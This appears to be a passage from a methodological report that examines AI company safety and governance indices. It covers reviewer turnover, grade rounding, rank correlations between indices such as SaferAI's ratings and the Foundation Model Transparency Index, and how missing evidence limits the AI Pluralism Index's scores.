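Six of the eight reviewers from the winter 2025 edition returned in summer 2026, and one new reviewer joined. The institute calls the panel largely unchanged, but a small turnover can matter when scores move by a few hundredths of a point. If the two who left had graded half a point higher than the other six, and the newcomer graded like those six, every company's score would fall by 0.125 without any change in its practices (own calculation, assuming that everyone grades every domain). Anthropic's score fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. A change in severity would move all companies in the same direction, so it can't explain both Meta's rise of 0.22 and xAI's fall of 0.52.

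The simplest test is to recompute the grades in both editions using only the six returning reviewers and the domains that each graded both times. This removes the effect of panel turnover, but not the effects of the two indicators added in 2026 or of reviewers becoming stricter. To measure those effects, the institute could ask the current panel to regrade a few companies using the previous edition's evidence.

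V-Dem uses a similar method for new experts. Besides recent years, they rate their country in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, which gives them the same long historical reference as experts who rated the whole period. V-Dem's *Download the data* also advises against comparing index values between versions of the dataset, partly because experts can revise their earlier ratings. Users following a country over time should take all the years from one version. For the AI Safety Index, by contrast, the institute prints each company's old grade beside the new one without regrading the old evidence.

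### Leaving out each reviewer in turn

Recomputing the averages, leaving out one reviewer at a time, shows whether a result depends on one person. In the invented panel, leaving out the harsh reviewer C raises every company's average by 0.33 to 0.50 but doesn't change the order. Leaving out B, who isn't generally harsh, makes X and Y tie at 1.50. B is the only reviewer who graded X above Y, so their order depends entirely on B.

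Outsiders can work out how extreme a reviewer would have to be to decide the order of two companies in the AI Safety Index, even without seeing the individual grades. If k reviewers graded every domain and the published gap between the companies is G, leaving out one reviewer reverses their order only if that reviewer's own grades put the higher-ranked company ahead by more than k × G.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. If all seven reviewers graded everything, removing one would reverse the order only if that reviewer had placed Anthropic more than 2.66 points ahead, about the distance from an A to a D+. With only three reviewers per domain, the threshold would be 1.14 points, a much more plausible gap. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points, so almost any difference of opinion could decide their order (own calculations).

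The institute could publish each company's lowest and highest score and rank across the seven recalculations. It shouldn't attach a reviewer's name to each result, because readers could then work out that person's average grade for the company by subtraction.

### How V-Dem adjusts for its experts

V-Dem asks at least five experts, where it can find them, to rate each country on each question. Many questions have levels such as "somewhat" and "mostly", which experts understand differently. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, argue that plain averages are inappropriate when there is strong evidence of such differences. Even identical ratings don't prove that the experts agree, since a strict expert's "mostly" may describe a better situation than a lenient one's.

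Their model assumes that each country has a true position z on a continuous scale and that each expert perceives it with some error e. An expert chooses level k if:

threshold(k − 1) < z + e ≤ threshold(k)

In the model, each expert has their own thresholds, which represent severity, and their own typical size of error, which represents reliability. If experts A and C both perceive a country at 2.5, but A's threshold for "mostly" is 2.3 and C's is 3.0, A will choose "mostly" and C will choose a lower level. The model estimates the thresholds, the experts' reliability and the countries' true positions together. It gives more weight to reliable experts and produces an uncertainty range for each country.

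The model can distinguish a harsh expert from a badly governed country only if experts have rated some of the same things. Most experts rate one country, so V-Dem also asks some of them to rate a second, and about 12% do. Since 2015/16, it has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. These adjustments matter because V-Dem has found that experts from a country judge it more harshly than foreign experts do. But Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't detect differences in severity where too few experts' ratings overlap, and that it doesn't account for most other systematic biases. The model therefore wouldn't correct a halo effect.

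Seven reviewers are too few for the full model. With 13 possible grades from A+ to F, the model would have to estimate 12 thresholds and one measure of reliability for each reviewer from at most 54 grades. V-Dem has only about five experts per question in each country, but they often rate more than a century of history, and ratings from thousands of other experts help estimate where thresholds usually lie.

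Seven are enough for a simpler model with a single severity figure per reviewer. The AI Safety Index has an advantage over V-Dem here, because reviewers who share a domain all grade the same nine companies. If a reviewer typically differs from colleagues by half a grade point, grades for nine companies give an estimate of that reviewer's average severity with a standard error of about 0.17 points (own calculation, treating companies as independent). That is precise enough to detect a reviewer who is a full letter harsher than colleagues, but not one who is a tenth of a point harsher.

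The institute could improve the estimate by adding descriptions of two or three imaginary companies to each edition. If reviewers graded the same descriptions every time, the institute could also compare new panel members with former ones.

A rater's severity can't be measured when there is only one rater. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, one analyst gave all 36 ratings, so a low rating could reflect a weak institution or a strict analyst. The paper cites V-Dem as an example of what several coders make possible, and describes adding independent raters as its most important next step.

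### What 2.28 is worth

OpenAI scored 2.28 in summer 2026. The institute grades this score as a C in its table of results but as a C+ in the paragraph above the table. On the US scale, a C is worth 2.0 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so 2.28 is a C if scores are rounded down and a C+ if they are rounded to the nearest grade.

The table follows the first rule throughout. xAI, for example, gets an F for 0.65, although a D- is worth 0.7. The second rule would raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-, but Anthropic has a C+ in both the table and the text, so the text doesn't follow that rule consistently. The C+ for OpenAI is therefore probably a mistake, perhaps left over from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, in which OpenAI earned a C+ with 2.31.

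Rounding to the nearest grade would change six of the nine overall grades. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail, whereas the institute reports three failing companies (own calculation). Either rule is defensible, but the institute should state which one it uses, because the number of failing companies is one of its main findings.

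Grade boundaries also distort changes over time. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and crossed a boundary, so the table has a downward arrow beside its previous grade. Google DeepMind's fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither has an arrow because both companies kept their grades. Assuming all seven reviewers graded every domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of its 42 individual grades had been one step higher (own calculation).

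The steps between grades are also uneven. Moving from a C to a C+ adds 0.3 points, but moving from an F to a D- adds 0.7, so a reviewer's choice between an F and a D- affects the score more than twice as much. If one of seven reviewers had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F in one domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.017, more than the published gap between it and Z.ai (own calculation).

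## Comparing an index with other indices

Comparing an index with one made by other people can reveal mistakes that its own coders or reviewers share. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Before seeing the results, write down which other indices should correlate with this one, how strongly, and what result would count as a failure.
2. Keep only the companies or countries that both indices rate, and choose editions that cover the same period.
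3. Calculate Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, two measures of how similar two rankings are.
4. Calculate an interval for the correlation.
5. Look at the companies whose ranks differ most and find out why.

The first step matters because a team can justify almost any correlation after seeing it. It could present 0.9 as confirmation of its index, or 0.3 as a sign that the index measures something new.

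### Predicting the correlation

Predictions of how closely two indices will agree should be based on their indicators, because names and categories can mislead. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts national AI indices into two main groups, one on development and adoption and the other on governance and responsibility. It puts both Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Ranking and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index in the first group. Yet India is in the top three in Stanford's ranking and 27th in Oxford Insights', according to Telecomlive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness*. Stanford's result reflects India's talent, research and start-ups, while Oxford Insights' reflects middling governance, regulation and public-sector capability. Anyone who had compared the indicators would have expected this gap, although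 one country doesn't determine how well two indices correlate overall.

A low correlation between two indices is a warning sign only if they are meant to measure the same thing. In that case, at least one of them must be wrong about many companies.

A very high correlation can mean that a new index is redundant. If it correlates at 0.95 with an older index that takes a tenth of the work, the new ranking adds little, although the individual indicators may still be useful. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. But credit raters all estimate the same fairly well-defined quantity, the probability that a borrower will default. Good AI governance has no such definition, so a correlation of 0.99 between two governance indices would more likely come from shared sources.

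The most useful predictions compare two correlations. For example, a transparency index should correlate more strongly with another measure of transparency than with a measure of how companies prepare for extreme risks. If it doesn't, the measures may mainly reflect something more general, such as how much a company publishes.

### Five companies in common

SaferAI's ratings of frontier safety frameworks and the AI Safety Index have five companies in common:

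| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) |

Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each company's two ranks. For n companies without ties, it is:

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

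Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one rank, so rho is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24), or 0.9. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of companies. The two indices put nine of the ten pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Tau is usually lower than rho, so a tau from one study isn't comparable with a rho from another. Tied companies each get the average of their ranks, and rho is then calculated as the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

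Chance could fairly easily produce a rho of 0.9 with only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders, five match SaferAI's at least this well: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. Another five come equally close to the exact reverse, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With five companies, only a perfect match or reversal gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with four companies no order does.

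A p-value tests only whether the rankings are unrelated, which few people would expect of two AI safety ratings. An interval is more useful because it shows how weak or strong the relationship might be. A common approximation first converts rho to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

standard error of z = √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3))

The 95% interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back to the scale of rho. For SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, it runs from −0.17 to almost 1 (own calculation). The formula is rough for so few companies, and it treats them as a random sample when they are the best-known developers. Still, five companies are too few to distinguish a weak relationship from a nearly perfect one.

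If the observed rho is 0.8, the confidence interval stays above 0.6 only with about 34 companies or more. No company index in this comparison covers that many, but national indices cover enough countries. With the 135 countries of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the interval around 0.8 would be 0.72 to 0.86 (own calculations).

Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. SaferAI scores Anthropic one percentage point above OpenAI, and Meta one point above Google DeepMind. Rho would be 1 if only Meta and Google DeepMind changed places, and 0.8 if only Anthropic and OpenAI did.

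The correlation with SaferAI's ratings also depends on which edition of the AI Safety Index is used. Stelling and colleagues rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, while the summer 2026 edition of the index uses evidence up to June 2026. The winter 2025 edition is closer in time. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 points and Meta 1.10, which puts Meta last of the five instead of fourth and lowers rho from 0.9 to 0.7 (own calculation). SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the best comparison now would use those scores with the summer edition.

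### Eight companies in common

The AI Safety Index and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index have eight companies in common, if Google counts as the same company as Google DeepMind. Wan and colleagues scored them out of 100:

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 46 (1st) | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 35 (3rd) | 1 |
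| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 41 (2nd) | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 31 (5th) | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (5th) | 26 (6th) | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 (6th) | 14 (8th) | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (7th) | 32 (4th) | 3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (8th) | 18 (7th) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so rho is 1 − 6 × 18 / (8 × 63), or 0.79. The indices put 23 of the 28 pairs in the same order, so tau is 0.64. The exact p-value is about 0.03 for either measure, and the interval for rho runs from 0.06 to 0.97 (own calculations). The two rankings are probably related, but the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

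Most of the agreement comes from both indices placing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other five companies. Among those five, rho is only 0.2 (own calculation). The comparison therefore supports the claim that the top three are ahead of the rest, but it gives almost no evidence on whether Meta does better than Alibaba or xAI.

DeepSeek has the largest difference in rank, and without it rho would be 0.93 (own calculation). It gets 75% of the transparency index's points for basic information about the model and 44% for information on computing, while OpenAI gets none in either group. But DeepSeek gets no points for monitoring its model after release or for reducing risks in use. The AI Safety Index mostly covers risk management, and DeepSeek has an F in four of that index's six domains. The two indices measure different things here, so the difference in rank isn't evidence of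 an error in either.

One of the six domains in the AI Safety Index is information sharing, which should correlate with the transparency index more strongly than the other domains do. Its rho is 0.75, only the fourth highest of the six, while the domain on current harms, which relies heavily on benchmark results, has a rho of 0.91 (own calculations from the published letter grades). With eight companies, these differences could easily be due to chance. But the prediction failed, so the overall correlation of 0.79 is weak evidence that either index measures its own subject well. It may mainly show that the same three companies do better on most things.

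The comparison also covers only companies that both indices rate, and a correlation among them doesn't necessarily hold for the others. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have the three highest transparency scores, but the AI Safety Index doesn't rate them. If they also took the top three places for safety, in the same order, rho would be 0.92 across eleven companies. If they took the last three, it would be −0.28 (own calculations). G42, an AI company that comes third in SaferAI's ratings, is in neither of the other indices. An outside comparison would be especially useful for G42, because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

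The following table summarises the comparisons, all calculated for this report from published scores:

| Indices | Companies in common | rho | tau | 95% interval for rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.17 to 1.00 |
| SaferAI and AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.59 to 0.98 |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026, and transparency index | 8 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.06 to 0.97 |
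| AI Safety Index, winter 2025, and transparency index | 7 | 0.71 | 0.52 | −0.20 to 0.96 |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 | 0.47 | −0.54 to 0.95 |

### Indices that share evidence

Two indices that use the same material will agree partly for that reason. For example, the safety frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. The index's existential safety domain also uses research tracking from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that rates AI companies.

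National indices can also agree because they share a data source. Stanford's ranking of countries by AI skills and more than a dozen indicators in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index rely on data from LinkedIn, according to Chatham House (2023). If few of a country's AI specialists use LinkedIn, both indices will probably underrate it, and their agreement won't be independent evidence that the rating is right.

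If the institute's reviewers had simply copied SaferAI's scores in the safety frameworks domain, and the six domains were otherwise unrelated and varied equally, the two indices' overall scores would still correlate at about 0.41 (1/√6, own calculation). A correlation of 0.4 between indices that overlap this much would therefore be no evidence that they support each other.

The best remedy is to remove the shared part and recalculate the correlation. Averaging the published grades for the other five domains leaves the order of the five companies unchanged, so rho is still 0.9. Rho also stays the same after removing existential safety (own calculations). The shared domain is therefore not the only reason the rankings agree. But reviewers who have read SaferAI's evidence on a company's framework may let it influence their grades in other domains, and removing one domain doesn't correct for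 that influence.

The companies' own documents are the largest shared source, and no one can remove that overlap either. If a company describes a safety process that it doesn't follow, every index that takes the description at face value will make the same mistake. A team can still list the sources of both indices and say which evidence is independent. Incident reports, court records and tests by outsiders provide a better independent check than another reading of the same policies.

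### Why SaferAI rates Meta level with Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their decision to rate only explicit commitments in the frameworks. Meta's framework makes clearer commitments on modelling risks and describes monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other ratings also count safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement rather than contradict each other.

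The explanation is plausible for AI Lab Watch. Meta scores about level with Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, where its one-point lead is too small to show that its framework is better, but only a quarter as high in AI Lab Watch's. A rating that counts research could easily produce that difference. SaferAI could test the explanation by applying its 2024 rule, which covered all of a company's public documents, to the two companies' current documents. If the explanation is right, Google DeepMind should move well ahead.

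The explanation works less well for the AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues also mention. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for safety frameworks, without counting research or model cards. The four indicators for that domain, unchanged from the summer edition, follow SaferAI's structure, so the reviewers rated Google DeepMind's framework a full letter higher on much the same questions. By summer 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta.

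This may be because the reviewers penalised discretionary wording less, or gave more weight to risk treatment, the only one of SaferAI's four dimensions in which Google DeepMind leads Meta. A good general impression of Google DeepMind may also have influenced them. The published grades don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the two ratings differ on the frameworks themselves.

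### Splitting disagreement into scope, measurement and weights

Berg and colleagues developed a way to find out why ratings disagree. They studied ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance, which investors use to choose shares. Six agencies rated the same 924 companies, and the correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The average was 0.30 for corporate governance alone.

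Disagreement between rating agencies can be divided into three parts. Scope disagreement arises when one agency covers a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Measurement disagreement arises when agencies judge the same topic differently. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight disagreement arises when agencies give the same topics different weights.

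An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two indices rate the same company:

| Topic | Index A: score and weight | Index B: score and weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | 80, weight 0.5 | 60, weight 0.4 |
| Testing | 60, weight 0.3 | 50, weight 0.4 |
| Research | 50, weight 0.2 | not covered |
| Lobbying | not covered | 20, weight 0.2 |
| Total | 68 | 48 |

The difference of 20 points splits as follows:

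1. **Scope:** research adds 10 points to A's total and lobbying adds 4 to B's, so scope accounts for 6 points.
2. **Measurement:** for the two shared topics, give both indices the same weights, here the averages 0.45 and 0.35. The scores differ by 20 and 10, so measurement accounts for 0.45 × 20 + 0.35 × 10, or 12.5 points.
3. **Weight:** the remaining 1.5 points come from the different weights.

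The agencies' indicators didn't match, so Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of them into 64 categories, such as water and supply chains, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category. The estimated formulas explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the agencies' ratings.

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but these shares varied widely between pairs of agencies. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, while measurement accounted for 79% between Moody's and Refinitiv. For three pairs the contribution of weight was negative, meaning that differences in weight partly offset the other differences.

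The result suggests that arguing about weights would do little to bring those ratings together. This may not hold for AI governance indices, which differ more in subject. The results also depend on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, scope would have explained all of the disagreement. Repeating the analysis with a standard set of 26 categories gave them similar results, and this is a sensible check for anyone who uses the method.

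Applying this method here would require both indices' scores for each company and indicator, their weights, and a shared set of categories. SaferAI publishes all 780 of its scores and its weights. The transparency index also publishes its indicator scores, and each indicator counts for one point, so comparing the two wouldn't require regression. They share some topics, such as risk thresholds, but most transparency indicators concern data, computing or use, which SaferAI's criteria barely cover. Differences in scope would therefore probably explain most of the disagreement. With only six shared companies, publishing the breakdown of the disagreement for each company would be better than publishing an average percentage.

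The AI Safety Index can't be split in this way, because its reviewers grade whole domains and set their own weights within them. If they also graded each of the four framework indicators, anyone could check whether the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind comes from how they measure the indicators or how they weight them.

Even a complete split doesn't show which index is right. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building reference datasets with language models and human experts, and comparing ratings with those instead of only with each other. In a modest version for AI governance, lawyers or auditors would establish the correct answers for a few dozen indicators. Forcing every index to use one method would be a worse solution. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) warn that standardising sustainability ratings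 would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Coding errors usually make two indices correlate less than the qualities they measure. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without those errors:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Here reliability is the share of the variation in an index's scores that reflects real differences between companies. If two indices correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √0.56, or about 0.80. The formula is meant for ordinary correlations between scores and is only approximate for ranks.

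The correction also increases uncertainty. With 20 companies, the interval around a correlation of 0.60 is about 0.17 to 0.84. Dividing both ends by √0.56 widens it to 0.23 to 1.12 (own calculation), although a correlation cannot exceed 1. This calculation assumes the reliabilities are exact, but a team usually has to estimate them from a small sample too.

Another easy mistake is to put kappa into the formula. Kappa describes agreement on individual codes, but the formula requires the reliability of the companies' total scores. For the 2025 transparency index, the estimated kappa is about 0.75, but the reliability of a coder's total is about 0.99, because two coders' totals typically differ by only 3.3 points while the companies range from 14 to 95. Among the eight companies that are also in the AI Safety Index, scores vary less, so the reliability is 0.95. It falls to 0.73 for these eight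 if coder differences on any two indicators for the same company correlate at just 0.05 (own calculations from the codes before discussion). Using kappa would usually overcorrect, while assuming independent errors could undercorrect.

Since the individual grades behind the AI Safety Index are confidential, outsiders should leave its correlations with other indices uncorrected.

The correction can also make shared errors look like stronger evidence. It assumes that the two indices' errors are unrelated and so only weaken the correlation. If both teams missed the same document or believed the same false claim, those errors may already have raised the correlation, and the formula raises it further. The correction is therefore least suitable for indices that share evidence. A team that uses it should also publish the uncorrected correlation, which describes the scores people see.

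## How missing evidence limits what a score can show

In the pilot of the AI Pluralism Index, the team found evidence for only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI, the developer with the highest coverage, and the median was about 18%. A typical developer's score therefore depends heavily on how the formula treats the roughly four-fifths of indicators for which the team found no evidence.

Mushkani defines three scores. The evidence score counts every unknown as zero, the known-only score leaves unknowns out, and the optimistic score gives them full credit. The index has four groups of indicators, called pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Take a pillar with n indicators, k of which have a known code between 0 and 1, and let s be the sum of those codes:

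evidence score = s / n

known-only score = s / k

optimistic score = (s + n − k) / n

Suppose a pillar has 10 indicators and coders find evidence on four, which earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The sum is 3, so the evidence score is 0.30, the known-only score 0.75 and the optimistic score 0.90.

The optimistic score minus the evidence score is (n − k) / n, which is 1 minus the pillar's coverage. The overall score averages the four pillars, so the gap between a developer's lowest and highest possible overall scores is 1 minus its average coverage, whatever the known codes are. At 40% average coverage, the gap is 0.60. Errors in the known codes add further uncertainty.

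### What the pilot says about rank

Mushkani presents the pilot results as known-only scores. Within a pillar, the evidence score equals coverage times the known-only score. If a developer's coverage is the same in all four pillars, the published figures are therefore enough to work out its range:

| Developer | Coverage | Known-only score | Lowest (evidence) | Highest (optimistic) | Middle of the range |
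|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Anthropic | 28% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| A developer at 0.15 with median coverage | 18% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The last three columns are this report's own calculations. Uneven coverage across pillars would shift a range without changing its width. For example, if OpenAI had 70% coverage and a known-only score of 0.60 in transparency, and 30% coverage in each of the other pillars, its range would be 0.16 to 0.76.

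The ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't establish the order of any two of these developers. The optimistic scores reverse the published order because they give full credit for unknowns, and OpenAI has the fewest. The actual midpoints of the ranges are nearly equal, with the developer at 0.15 slightly ahead, although Mushkani calls the known-only score the midpoint.

For one developer to rank above another with certainty, its lowest score has to exceed the other's highest. If both have the same coverage in every pillar and their known-only scores differ by g, this requires:

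coverage > 1 / (1 + g)

OpenAI leads Anthropic by 0.12, so both would need coverage above 89% to rule out missing evidence reversing their order. The developers in third and eleventh place are about 0.03 apart and would need 97% (own calculations).

That is a strict test, since it assumes that one developer fails on every unknown indicator and the other gets full credit on all of them. A more useful question is how well a developer would have to do on its unknown indicators to catch a rival:

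required average on unknowns = (rival's score − own evidence score) / (1 − own coverage)

The developer at 0.15 would need to average 0.36 on its unknown indicators to reach OpenAI's 0.32, more than twice its average on the known ones. A developer at 0.14 with median coverage would need only 0.18 to reach one at 0.17 (own calculations, which hold the rival's score fixed). OpenAI's lead is therefore somewhat more credible than the order from third to eleventh place, which could change if developers scored only slightly higher on the unknown indicators than on the known ones.

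The pilot supports the narrower claim that the team found more verifiable evidence of pluralistic practices at OpenAI than elsewhere. In the conference version, Mushkani describes early comparisons as a baseline "rather than a definitive ranking", which is fair.

### When coders enter "no" instead of "unknown"

The known-only score works only if coders separate "no" from "unknown" in the same way, and Mushkani's rules conflict on this. The scoring model treats an unknown as a missing value. But under the general rubric for indicators with partial credit, coders enter a zero when there is "no verifiable artifact", meaning no public document or record that proves the practice. In the example for model cards, they likewise enter 0 if the card is absent.

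Consider two coders who score the pillar with 10 indicators. They find the same documents and give the same codes on the first four indicators, and neither finds anything on the other six. Coder A follows the model and enters "unknown", while coder B follows the rubric and enters 0:

| | Coverage | Evidence score | Known-only score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: six unknowns | 40% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
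| Coder B: six zeros | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The known-only scores differ by 0.45 even though the coders agree about everything they read. Coder B's range has also shrunk to a single point, which makes the result look certain, although B knows no more than A. Only the evidence score is unaffected.

A smaller difference would be enough to change the pilot ranking. If the coders rating OpenAI had entered "no" instead of "unknown" on another 24% of the indicators, spread evenly across the pillars, OpenAI's known-only score would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.20, the same as Anthropic's (own calculation).

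Coders in the pilot may have scored some missing evidence as zero. Mushkani requires every code to have a link to a public document or an outside evaluation. A relevant document would normally earn at least 0.5 on an indicator with partial credit, yet half of the developers have known-only scores near 0.14. On indicators that allow only 0, 0.5 or 1, an average that low means at least 72% of the known codes are zeros (own calculation). Some of these zeros could be documented failures, but others may be cases where the coders found nothing.

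Alternatively, the published figures may be mislabeled evidence scores. OpenAI's score is 0.80 times its coverage, Anthropic's is 0.71 times its coverage, and a score of 0.14 is 0.78 times the median coverage. Evidence scores would follow this pattern if documented practices earned about three-quarters of full credit on average. OpenAI's range would then be 0.32 to 0.92 and Anthropic's 0.20 to 0.92 (own calculations). The ranking would be just as uncertain, because the width of each range depends only on coverage. The release dataset, which Mushkani says contains the evidence scores, should show whether the label is right.

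Coders should enter "no" only when they have evidence of absence, such as a company's statement that it has no appeals process or an auditor's finding that none exists. A failed search also counts as evidence of absence if the practice has to be known to outsiders to work. Users can't appeal through a channel they don't know about, and a public consultation that nobody can find didn't take place in any useful sense. But an internal procedure for responding to incidents can work well without anyone outside the company knowing about it, so failing to find one doesn't justify a "no".

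The team can therefore decide for each indicator, before coding starts, whether to code a failed search as "no" or "unknown". If half of OpenAI's unknown indicators concerned practices that have to be public, coding those as "no" would lower its highest possible score from 0.73 to 0.43 (own calculation). Unlike coder B's, this gain in precision would be real, because the team would have a reason for each zero.

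### When silence is the finding

In a transparency index, a zero for missing information is correct unless the coders overlooked a public document. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, as arguing that if a rigorous search finds nothing on an indicator, the company hasn't been transparent about it. A company that discloses paying its workers less than a living wage still gets the point, because the index doesn't rate responsibility.

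AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in the 2024 edition but not in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. Zeros for 2025 are right in an index of disclosure but would be wrong in a rating of environmental practice, because the missing figures don't show whether the company stopped measuring its energy use or whether that use rose or fell.

A company can also earn a point while the underlying fact remains unknown. According to Stanford HAI, companies got a point on some indicators in the 2023 index if they withheld the information but justified doing so. In 2025, Wan and colleagues generally gave a point to companies that clearly explained that a contract prohibited disclosure. Under the indicator notes reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, a developer that reports doing no data curation still gets the point for data curation. These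 rules suit a measure of transparency, but someone who reuses the scores to study conduct has to read the justification behind each point.

A company that doesn't disclose its practices may be behaving well, behaving badly or have little to report. When Bommasani and colleagues asked companies to submit reports in 2024, the 14 that did so disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data, so they had not been hiding bad treatment of such workers when they earlier disclosed nothing about wages and working conditions. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

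Those 14 companies chose to answer, and five others that the team contacted provided no report. Companies with something to hide are probably less likely to volunteer, so the newly disclosed facts don't show what the rest would have revealed. But refusing doesn't prove bad conduct. In 2025 one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

The AI Pluralism Index sets out to measure how far the people affected by AI can shape it in practice, but it gives credit only for practices with public proof. It doesn't count documents behind a login or confidentiality agreement, or private assurances to the team. Mushkani acknowledges that the index may undercount internal practices and is biased towards documentation in English. Its evidence score is therefore a good measure of publicly verifiable practice, but it probably underrates what some developers do, especially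 those that publish mainly in other languages.

### Which score to report for which use

Mushkani recommends the evidence score for procurement and safety-critical uses, with minimum levels for the overall score, each pillar and coverage. This is sensible because a buyer shouldn't rely on a safeguard that nobody can verify. The score also rewards publication, since proving another practice can't lower it. Its main drawback is that it penalises developers with little time for paperwork.

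Buyers should choose the minimum with coverage in mind, since an evidence score can never exceed coverage. A minimum of 0.5 would have excluded every developer in the pilot, however well it scored on the evidence the team found. Unlike the compilers of a public index, buyers can also ask suppliers directly for the missing documents. If a supplier can't produce a vulnerability policy when a contract depends on it, that is much stronger evidence that it doesn't have one than a failed web search.

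Mushkani recommends the known-only score for research and for tracking developers over time, together with the full range and the coverage of each pillar. The argument for this score is that a missing document shouldn't count as a bad practice. But leaving an unknown out gives the same result as filling it with the average of the pillar's known codes. That is reasonable only if the unknown practices are about as good as the known ones, and companies have an obvious reason to publish the better ones. Other indices, including the Global Index on Responsible AI, fill some gaps with estimates.

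The known-only score can also fall when a developer discloses more, which gives developers a reason to publish only their best policies. Suppose a developer has codes of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three of a pillar's 10 indicators, then publishes a basic complaints procedure that earns 0.5 on a fourth. Its known-only score falls from 0.83 to 0.75, while its evidence score rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

Researchers who compare two developers should therefore use only the indicators known for both, and report how many there are. If coverage is 40% for one developer and 18% for the other, at most 18% of the indicators are known for both. To measure change over time, researchers should compare only the indicators known in both releases and report the change in coverage separately. Otherwise a developer's score can change because the team found different documents, even if the developer's practices stayed the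 same. If a pillar has no known indicators, the known-only formula divides by zero, and the team should leave that pillar's score blank rather than average the other pillars without saying so.

The optimistic score is useful only as an upper limit. If a buyer required a true score of at least 0.75, OpenAI's limit of 0.73 would rule it out, while Anthropic and the developer at 0.15 would remain possible because less is known about them. If a developer published nothing and nobody else had evidence about it, its optimistic score would be 1. This makes the score unsuitable for ranking developers, but publishing it next to the evidence score lets readers see how much of the result is missing.

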